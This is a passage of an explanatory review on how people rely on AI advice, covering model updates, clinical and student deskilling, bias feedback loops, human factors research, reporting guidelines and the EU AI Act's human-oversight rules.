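What people learn about where one version of an AI goes wrong may not apply to another version. Stringham and colleagues compared several models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill they required. They looked for groups in which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, since users could learn to avoid the AI for those. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, with 11.2% of its errors.

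Someone who had learned all five weaknesses and then moved to GPT-4o would have had at least four outdated rules, and would have avoided the AI on problems it could now mostly solve. They would also have found its remaining errors harder to predict, because almost nine in ten fell outside the one group worth teaching. This is partly due to the threshold the researchers chose, since an accurate model will have few groups with so many errors. But users face the same problem, because a better AI makes fewer mistakes and they may follow no pattern that a person could remember.

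An update can improve the AI but make joint performance worse. In the earlier example, a new version might fix the unusual cases but be wrong in 40 of 50 cases of a kind that the old version handled well.

| Kind of case | Number | Old AI right | New AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weak spot | 100 | 18 | 95 | 80 |
| New weak spot | 50 | 49 | 10 | 40 |
| All others | 850 | 833 | 833 | 680 |
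| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 938 | 800 |

A person who overruled the old AI only in its weak spot got 962 cases right. If they keep overruling the new AI in that same spot, they get 923, which is fewer than the new AI gets alone. If they knew what had changed, they could get 968. If they were told only that the new version is almost four percentage points more accurate, which is true, they still wouldn't know what to do differently.

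An AI's uneven ability can have the same effect even without an update. A lawyer who has found a chatbot reliable on one type of contract may start using it for another that looks similar, but the Dell'Acqua experiment suggests that an AI can perform well on one task and poorly on a similar-looking one.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring an AI's abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and comparing them with what a task demands. An organisation could in principle repeat this for every new version and tell its staff which tasks to treat differently. Another approach is to search a model's errors automatically for patterns and teach them to users. Stringham and colleagues found that people who had learned such patterns got better at anticipating when the AI would fail, but their accuracy on the task didn't improve.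 The automatic methods they tested had mixed success and often missed patterns the researchers already knew were there.

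## How reliance and skill change with repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they show how people respond to an unfamiliar AI. Someone who uses the same system for months learns about it and may come to rely on it more or less. The Virginia judges, for example, seemed to use their risk scores less over time. Long-term users also get less practice at deciding without the AI. Reliance and skill affect each other, because people need skill of their own to notice when the AI is wrong.

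### Learning which advice to trust

To learn when an AI fails, a person has to find out promptly and reliably whether its answers were right. The cases it gets wrong must also share a recognisable feature, or the person can learn only its average accuracy.

Much professional work doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and the software leaves a tenth of the cancers unmarked. That makes 30 cancers and three misses a year. If the radiologist also overlooks one of the three, they may not find out until the woman notices a lump a year or two later, and they may never find out if she goes to a different hospital. Three examples a year, some of them delayed or never reported back, are too few to learn easily what kind of cancer the software misses. Judges never find out whether the people they detained needed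 to be detained.

Even prompt and accurate feedback can teach people to trust the wrong advisor. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people, who were paid according to their choices. In the first, experienced participants gave advice on choosing between lotteries and tended to favour the option that usually paid more, even when its average payoff was lower. In the other four, new participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they didn't know, with conflicting advice from a human and an algorithm. One advisor favoured the option with the higher average payoff, and the other the option that usually paid more.

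Advice that is better in most rounds can still lower a person's average outcome. In an invented example, one lottery always gives 3 points. Another has a 90% chance of giving 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 10, so it averages 2.6. An advisor who always recommends the second lottery gives the better tip in about nine rounds out of ten, but people who keep following the advice average 0.4 points less per round than with the first. There is a 35% chance that the big loss won't occur in the first ten rounds.

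Participants came to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, favoured the options that were better most of the time. This often reversed their initial preference, so a preference for human or machine advice may not last long once people see results. The effect depended on how easily participants could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

If this carries over to ordinary software, people will learn to trust an assistant that saves ten minutes on each of nine tasks and destroys a day's work on the tenth. The feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend would have to show people how much damage each error did, as well as how often the AI was right.

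### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on randomly chosen days.

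The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

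This study was observational, with no comparison centres that went without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

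The paper's own figures partly support that doubt. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they were still practising unaided. Detection with AI in the same period was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the software helps at all, a fall in the aided rate is odd unless the doctors became less careful in general or the workload or the patients changed. The fall in unaided detection was also uneven, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Budzyń and colleagues raise that possibility for the centres with the highest starting rates.

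In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but disagree that it is a reason to use AI less. They describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should establish whether the effect is real.

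Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for it in a trial in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* follows 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

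| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent gain, to 36.3% in the last phase, almost disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the colonoscopies. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 in that phase. However, the trial can't rule out a loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

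The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen may search less actively on a day without them, but still be just as able to search.

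A Japanese study supports the same conclusion. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors also gain ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

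The case that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is therefore currently weak. But the Polish result makes it harder to measure what AI adds. During those three months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent benefit of about 3 percentage points. If using AI had lowered the unaided figure, some or all of that gap would reflect worse performance without AI rather than better detection with it. Randomised trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI could overstate its benefit in the same way.

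### Students who never build the skill

A student who hands work to an AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced doctor could lose. The evidence of harm is stronger for students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores during mathematics practice by 48%, but lowered their scores by 17% when they later took an exam without it.

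Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary study, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but has to read and manipulate a graph on the screen to solve a graph problem. If students were using AI, they should have spent less time on word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

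The time students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% in college and 31.3% in high school over eleven quarters. It fell by 9.0% in middle school and did not detectably change in Grade 5, where children presumably have less access to chatbots. In a separate set of college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised but not when supervised. A general improvement in students' speed would have appeared under both conditions.

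The researchers then examined 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision to questions testing whether they had retained earlier material. The platform had assigned these questions at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would have about a 64% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain by worse teaching or weaker students.

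The retention result is less certain than the change in study time, since its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The study also didn't link each student's hurried practice to that student's later answers. Still, together with the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, it is good evidence that getting answers from AI while learning leaves students knowing less. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) cites evidence that learners learn more from help that keeps them actively engaged than from finished answers.

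### How reliance and skill can reinforce each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, combine the two processes in a mathematical model. A person has skill *θ*, between 0 and 1, and gives a share *p* of their tasks to an AI with skill *a*. Skill grows through independent work and fades through delegation, and reliance grows whenever the AI's results look better than the person's own:

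rate of change of skill = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

rate of change of reliance = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

Δ sets how strongly skill fades without practice, and *κ* sets how quickly reliance adapts. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

Almost everyone in this model ends up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. Small differences at the start can decide which. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, a person exactly as skilled as the AI who starts by delegating slightly less than a third of their tasks gradually improves and stops using it. If they start slightly above a third, their skill slips below the AI's, which makes the AI look better, so they delegate more and their skill slips further. When the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.8, this tipping point is only about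 11% of tasks. For a person of any given skill, a better AI never raises the tipping point.

The person makes no obvious mistake, because each increase in reliance follows from an accurate comparison of results, but they don't account for the effect on their future skill. If they instead always delegated the same share *p* of their tasks, their skill would settle at (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), which is 0.67 when they delegate a fifth.

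Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data on real people, and its all-or-nothing outcomes are too extreme to be forecasts. The model also assumes that a person who kept practising would eventually outperform the AI. Where practice no longer gives people that advantage, delegation doesn't make the results worse, but it leaves the person unable to do the work or check it without the AI.

A related model, *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), covers workers who step in when an AI fails. In its main version, the amount they learn is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the AI's reliability. This product is 0.25 for an AI that works half the time and about 0.02 for one that works 98% of the time. Workers with a more reliable AI need their skill less often and get less practice before they need it.

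### How small biases grow

Repeated advice can also change people's own first judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

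The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels are nearly random but 53% of them are "sad", a network that can find no other pattern gets the most labels right by always answering "sad". A network the researchers trained on random labels with this same bias toward "sad" did so. When the labels were accurate apart from that bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

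New participants then judged faces on their own and showed no overall bias (49.9% "more sad"). Next they judged 300 more groups of faces, each time answering first, then seeing the biased network's answer and deciding whether to change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Since they gave these answers before seeing the network's, they had learned to see the faces more as it classified them, rather than copying its answer each time.

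Advice from other people had no such effect, partly because those people were less biased than the network and partly because their advice was labelled as human. When participants believed the network's answers came from a person, their bias increased less, to 55%.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. One that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. The researchers measured equally strong effects from the two algorithms, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

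The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, and found that 85% of its pictures of financial managers showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% beforehand. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase.

Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop, but they tested only one cycle, in which bias passed from people to an AI and back to people. In a second cycle, another network would be trained on the newly biased answers, and the bias might then grow further or level off. They also didn't test whether the bias lasts after people stop using the AI. Radiologists who read scans with the same software every day continue to be exposed to its advice.

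### Withholding advice

If constant advice dulls people's attention and skill, an AI could sometimes withhold it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, worked out when an AI should do this to preserve attention. Their example is a driver who stops listening to warnings altogether because the car warns of a collision every time they pull into their own garage.

In the model, a user alternates between familiar situations, where they always decide correctly on their own, and unfamiliar ones, where they do so 30% of the time. The AI's advice is never wrong, so a user who attends to it always decides correctly. Each piece of advice they didn't need makes them 30% less likely to attend to the next. After five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row, a user who was fully attentive at the start has only a 17% chance of attending to the next one, even if they need it. Attention recovers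 when advice prevents a mistake or when the user makes one.

In simulations, users were right 65.1% of the time with no advice, 83.6% with constant advice, and 86.6% with selective advice, where the AI mostly withheld advice in familiar situations. The gain over constant advice is modest and depends on users rarely needing help in familiar situations. If they are right 90% of the time on their own in those situations, selective advice adds about 2 percentage points. If they are right 80% of the time, the best policy is to advise every time.

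These results come from simulations without any human data. The model assumes the advice is always right, so paying more attention to the AI can only help, and overreliance cannot occur. It also holds the user's unaided accuracy fixed, so it cannot show whether withholding advice preserves skill.

To preserve skill, the AI might need to withhold advice on different cases than it would to protect attention. Silence on easy cases protects attention, but people learn little from cases they already get right. To build skill, the AI should hold back on cases that are difficult but within the person's reach, where they will make more mistakes. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) takes this second approach for tasks in which a person and a machine share control, such as performance driving. It estimates how much the person could learn from a situation and adjusts the assistance accordingly.

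More simply, hospitals could schedule periods with the AI switched off and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it, as Van de Sande and colleagues recommend. But the Polish centres already had many days without AI, and unaided detection still fell, so if AI caused the fall, such days are not enough to prevent it. Switching off a helpful AI can also harm patients. If the 3-point difference in Poland was real, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about three more patients per 100 colonoscopies. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulation, which puts no patient at risk. If the simulations used recorded cases with known outcomes, doctors could also find out immediately whether they were right and whether the AI was.

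## How human factors knowledge has been applied to AI

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation can erode the skills people need when it fails. Human factors researchers have been working on the problem ever since. In the past few years they have turned to AI, and their work has led to design advice and a reporting guideline for medical studies. One of their terms, automation bias, now appears in European law.

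### From automation to AI

Bainbridge pointed out that automation can make the human's part more important and more difficult. Engineers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but people still have to do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to monitor a system that is supposed to outperform them, and people are bad at watching for rare failures. When the automation does fail, they have to step in, usually quickly, even though they are out of practice and know less about the situation.

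The UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) describes a modern example in its white paper *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*. In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo with a safety driver on board. The software failed to classify a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road and didn't alert the driver, who was watching a TV show on a phone. The car hit and killed the pedestrian. As the researcher Peter Hancock put it, drivers who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required".

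Mica Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She thinks AI has all the old problems of automation and adds five new ironies. She was writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, so many of her examples are out of date. But for four of the five ironies, she predicts that things get harder for people as AI improves, so they are worth comparing with AI in late 2026.

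### Endsley's five ironies today

Endsley's first irony, that AI "is still not that intelligent", no longer holds as a general description. She argued that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words, and that machine learning performs badly in new situations and has no model of cause and effect. Models now solve research problems that nobody had solved, and GPT-5 easily outperformed the clinicians in the kidney trial.

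Part of the criticism still holds. One of Endsley's tests of real intelligence was performing well in unfamiliar situations, which current models do far better than those of 2023. Another was recognising the limits of one's own abilities, which models still do poorly, as their overconfidence shows.

The change matters because Endsley concluded from this irony that AI will not take over tasks completely, and so has to support human decisions. That conclusion now needs other reasons behind it, such as the legal and ethical ones discussed earlier. Where those don't apply, the AI's lack of intelligence is no longer a good general reason to keep a person involved.

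Endsley also argues that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, because machine learning leaves no explicit rules to inspect and the system keeps changing as it learns. The lack of rules is still a problem, but the second reason applies less well to most models in use today, which change when a company releases a new version instead of learning from each case. Users at least know when to update their mental model, though they still have to find out which mistakes are new.

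Another irony, Endsley argues, is that more capable AI makes people less likely to compensate for its shortcomings, because it lowers their situation awareness without their noticing. When people do notice that they have lost track of a situation, they normally act cautiously and gather more information. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, yet 45% reported more complacency and 21% said they relied on it too much. Autopilot could have both effects, because drivers using it can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others.

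Driving is very different from asking a chatbot for advice, but Shaw and Nave's participants also seemed not to sense that they should slow down when the chatbot was often wrong.

Endsley's next irony is that more intelligent AI is more obscure, so people find it harder to identify its limitations and biases. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she said that crude biases are easy to spot, such as an image generator often showing a man when asked for a doctor, but that those in more advanced systems are harder to recognise. The comparison of models on school mathematics problems supports this, since the better model's errors were harder to predict. But a hidden weakness that rarely causes a mistake may do less harm than an obvious one that causes many, so decisions could still improve overall even if Endsley is right.

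Endsley's last irony is that the more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is to judge how trustworthy it is. A well-designed instrument panel shows where a reading came from, how recent it is and whether other readings conflict with it, but a fluent paragraph shows none of this. Endsley cites a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That figure is no guide to today's models, but they still write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Many chatbots now link to their sources, so readers who open the links can see where the information came from.

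### What the main reviews recommend

Endsley recommends clear labels on anything an AI produces, displays that show what the system is doing and how well, and practice to maintain people's skills. She also wants companies to test the person and the AI together before release and again after each significant change. She says explanations help people build a mental model over time, while live information about the system's current state is more useful to someone who has only seconds to decide.

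The National Academies report on human–AI teaming, much of which concerns military work, bases its recommendations on how much of a task the AI takes over. It draws heavily on Endsley's research, so it is not independent support for her conclusions. The report concludes that AI that helps people understand a situation, especially by combining large amounts of data, is the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared. AI that recommends decisions can help if people can easily see the basis for its recommendations. AI that handles a whole function, from collecting data to acting, leaves people least able to cope when it is wrong.

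The report also points out that better displays only help once someone is looking at them. It therefore calls for research on ways to draw people's attention to unusual events and help them quickly work out what is going on.

Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods have argued that scales of automation treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a designer could move a task from one to the other without changing anything else. David Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels can vary over time and let researchers measure how automation affects workload and situation awareness. The National Academies side with Kaber and Endsley. The critics still have a point, because a scale of how much the machine does leaves out the new tasks the machine creates, such as checking its output.

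Healthcare researchers have put more emphasis on those new tasks. The CIEHF white paper, led by Mark Sujan, centrally argues that the real difficulties begin when an algorithm joins a clinical system, where staff, patients and other technology already depend on one another. In support, it cites *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care*, which Sujan and colleagues published in 2019.

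A test of diagnostic accuracy would not have revealed the problems that arose when clinics across Thailand began using a Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease. On stored images, the system was about as accurate as specialists. In the clinics, it rejected many photographs as too poor in quality, although human readers could interpret them. Staff spent time retaking the photographs, patients waited longer, and some received referrals they didn't need. Backlogs built up when the internet slowed down.

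### Eight principles and a sepsis alert

CIEHF sets out eight principles for AI in healthcare. For example, a designer could apply them to hospital software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis.

| Principle | What the designer would do |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Show the measurements behind each alert, how they have changed and what may happen next |
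| Workload | Measure the time that staff spend on alerts and data entry, and set the alert threshold with this in mind |
| Automation bias | Keep routine checks for patients without an alert, and flag patients whose records are too incomplete to assess |
| Explanation and trust | Let a doctor ask why the software raised an alert and what would have changed the result |
| Human–AI teaming | Make clear who has to respond, record what they do, and alert a colleague if nobody responds |
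| Training | Have staff practise recognising sepsis without the software, and practise handling wrong alerts |
| Relationships between staff and patients | Make a bedside visit part of the response, and check that nurses don't end up with less time for patients |
| Ethical issues | Compare missed cases and false alarms across groups of patients, protect their data, and settle who is responsible for mistakes |

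The designer would begin with a task analysis, a detailed study of how staff recognise and treat sepsis now, including shortcuts that aren't in the written procedures. They could test situation awareness by running a simulated shift, freezing it without warning and asking staff what is happening to each patient, what it means and what they expect next.

The software also needs accurate information. If a nurse has given an antibiotic but not yet recorded it, the software may keep sending warnings about a patient who is already receiving treatment.

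Workload can determine whether the alert helps. CIEHF mentions a widely used sepsis model that was significantly less accurate in an independent test than in its original evaluation and produced many false alerts. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients a month on its wards, 20 of whom develop sepsis, and each alert takes ten minutes to handle.

| Setting | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Staff time | Share of alerts that are real |
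|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 16 | 98 | 19 hours | 1 in 7 |
| Strict | 14 | 39 | 9 hours | 1 in 4 |

The algorithm finds more cases of sepsis on the sensitive setting. But if staff acted promptly on 60% of alerts when only one in seven was real, and on 80% when one in four was, about 10 patients would get prompt treatment with the sensitive setting and 11 with the strict one. The designer therefore needs to know how staff will respond before choosing a setting.

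CIEHF favours explanations that take the form of a dialogue over a fixed list of reasons. A doctor could ask whether the software would still have raised the alert if the patient's temperature had been normal, or why it suggests sepsis rather than dehydration. The white paper also warns that people may mistake a correlation in the data for a cause. For example, the model may have learned that patients often have sepsis when a doctor has ordered a blood test for infection. It could then raise an alert because of the order, and the doctor who placed the order would mistake the alert for independent evidence of sepsis. A good explanation would reveal that the alert was based on the order.

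CIEHF's white paper recommends explanation and training as protection against automation bias, but the experiments described earlier suggest that both are weaker than it implies. Explanations sometimes made people accept wrong advice, and training did not reduce omission errors in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator study. The most dangerous failure of a sepsis alert system is likewise a missed case, which leaves no alert to explain. Routine checks of patients without an alert are probably better protection.

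Practice without the system has more support. The National Academies cite evidence that periods of manual work help people keep their skills, and CIEHF notes that some nurses have become worse at calculating drug doses since "smart" infusion pumps began doing it for them. The pumps also illustrate the principle about relationships. A nurse adjusting an infusion by hand usually talks to the patient and may notice that they are frightened or in pain. An automatic pump could give the nurse more time with patients, or the hospital could fill the time saved with other work.

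### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the word "team", which appears throughout this literature. CIEHF applies a model of human teamwork in which members lead, monitor one another's performance, back one another up, adapt, and put the team's goals first. To be a teammate in this sense, the sepsis software needs information about the staff as well as the patients. It could then send an alert to a nurse who is free rather than one handling an emergency. If the software is only a tool, the designer can concentrate on making it predictable and easy to overrule.

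Endsley supports research on AI teammates, but advises against calling systems "intelligent" or "autonomous" because these words lead people to expect too much. The same objection seems to apply to "teammate", since people expect a colleague to speak up when a task is beyond them. CIEHF concedes that we may not want to think of AI as a new team member, but expects AI to play a more active part than earlier automation did. CIEHF also cites experiments suggesting that AI might make high-performing teams worse.

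The disagreement is easier to test when it is about who decides how much the AI does. In adaptive automation the system decides, and in adaptable automation the person does. According to the National Academies, the few studies that compare the two generally favour adaptable automation for workload, performance and users' preferences. That supports leaving the decision to the person, but people can be too busy to decide or have no time to do so. American fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The National Academies report that it has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

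Researchers also disagree about how much has to change around the AI. Endsley cites two meta-analyses in which showing people more about what a system was doing improved their situation awareness, and a better display costs much less than reorganising a ward. But the clinics in Thailand had problems with lighting, internet connections and waiting times that no display could have fixed. Redesigning the whole way of working can address such problems, but it makes it harder to tell which changes worked, as in the Swedish screening trial.

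For the sepsis alert, the choice of remedy should depend on why patients go untreated. If staff misunderstand the alert, the hospital needs a better display. If they understand it but no one is free to respond, the hospital needs more staff or fewer false alarms.

Human factors specialists may bear some responsibility for how little attention AI developers have paid to such questions. The CIEHF white paper describes its aim as modest, to start a conversation, and Endsley acknowledges that there has been relatively little research on how AI affects the skills people need. But the discipline was working on AI before chatbots arrived. CIEHF set up its group on digital health and AI in 2020, and human factors specialists helped write a guideline meant to bring their methods into medical AI studies, though their work may have been easy to overlook.

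### The DECIDE-AI guideline

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published the DECIDE-AI guideline after a 2021 letter called for small early clinical studies of AI. Their paper, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, lists what researchers should report when an AI advisor first influences the care of real patients. They note that human factors evaluations are common in aviation, the military and energy, but that few clinical AI studies report them.

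They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The 151 experts came from 18 countries and represented 20 groups, including clinicians, engineers, patients, regulators and human factors specialists. In the first round, 123 of them rated the importance of 54 possible items from 1 to 9 and suggested others. In the second, 138 rated a revised list of 53. A panel of 16 then met online in June 2021 and voted on each item, which needed 80% support to be included. Another 16 experts checked whether the wording was clear and practical.

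The result has 17 items specific to AI, some with several parts, and 10 that would suit almost any medical study. The AI items cover matters such as the system's intended use, the version tested, the data it received, errors and harm, and any changes made during the study. Several concern the people using it:

| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they were chosen, their characteristics and their training |
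| Human factors methods | The methods used, the situations studied and the users involved |
| Use in practice | How often people used the system, whether they used it as intended, and how it changed their work |
| Human–computer agreement | How far users agreed with the AI, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds |
| Human factors results | How usable the system was, and users' learning curves |

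A learning curve plots users' performance against their experience with a system. Suppose nurses handle 50% of sepsis alerts correctly in their first week and 80% by the sixth. A large trial that began in the first week would underestimate the alert's potential benefit. Researchers can plot the learning curve in an early study to find out when to start the large trial.

The item on agreement is valuable because it records what people did with the AI's advice. But researchers have to explain only why users depart from the advice, not why they follow it. A high rate of agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports users' first answers and whether the advice was right.

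The panel left out two topics that many people would expect: interpretability, meaning how well people can understand the AI's output and the reasons for it, and users' trust. There was no generally accepted way to measure either in clinical AI. Some experts also argued that an output can be clinically useful whether or not anyone can interpret it. The panel accepted that trust affects how much influence the AI has and that trust changes with experience. Vasey and colleagues say that the omissions reflect a need for research rather than a lack of interest, and that guidelines based on consensus tend to be conservative.

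Leaving out trust probably does little harm if a study reports reliance well, since reliance affects patients directly. A study can follow the guideline and still be poor, because the guideline covers reporting rather than method. The guideline also makes a comparison group optional. Early studies are meant to find problems before a larger trial, and they are usually too small to show whether the AI improves care.

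### What determines whether AI helps clinicians

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why AI advice helps clinicians in some studies but not in others. The review included only studies with at least 30 health professionals, and four factors came up often in the 45 that qualified.

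| Factor | Studies | Effect on clinicians' performance |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 34 | AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in 9 studies, non-experts more in 6 and experts more in 2 |
| Explanations | 19 | Better in 5 studies, no different in 6 and worse in 2 |
| Whether the advice was correct | 13 | Incorrect advice lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies |
| Attitudes to AI beforehand | 11 | No study measured it |

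The most consistent results concern the correctness of the advice and clinicians' attitudes to AI. Wrong advice made clinicians do worse. By the review's count, attitudes to AI influenced how readily clinicians accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies, but accepting more advice doesn't necessarily improve decisions. The mixed results for expertise and explanations are hard to interpret from counts alone, because a study that finds "no effect" may have been too small to detect one. The review also gives the total for expertise as 16, although its categories add up to 17.

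Jackson and colleagues suggest that the idea of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the advice is, can explain much of this. Experts tended to trust AI less than non-experts did. In some studies they also followed its advice less often, so they avoided some of its mistakes but missed some of its good advice. Whether they gained or lost overall depended on how good they were compared with the AI. Explanations often raised trust, which helped when the AI was right and could do harm when it was wrong. The review therefore recommends that researchers aim for appropriate trust instead of trying to increase trust in general.

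The review describes experts' lower trust as broadly appropriate because they have the least to gain from AI. That may have been true of the AI in most of these studies. Only three used large language models, and in 12 the "AI" was advice that the researchers had written or controlled. In the kidney trial, by contrast, clinicians did worse than they could have mainly because they rejected good advice. As AI improves, experts' habitual caution can make their decisions worse.

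Some other factors appeared in only one or two studies. In one, telling clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it was highly certain. In another, clinicians agreed more with advice when it was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as a neutral description. In a third, they performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also did slightly better in that order. Under time pressure, clinicians without AI became less accurate, while those with AI did as well as clinicians with no time limit.

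Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 36 concerned diagnosis. Designing a sepsis alert for a busy ward from these results alone would be risky.

### Rules on human oversight

The European Union has written some of this research into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

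When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If both have already seen the AI's match, their judgements may be less independent than intended.

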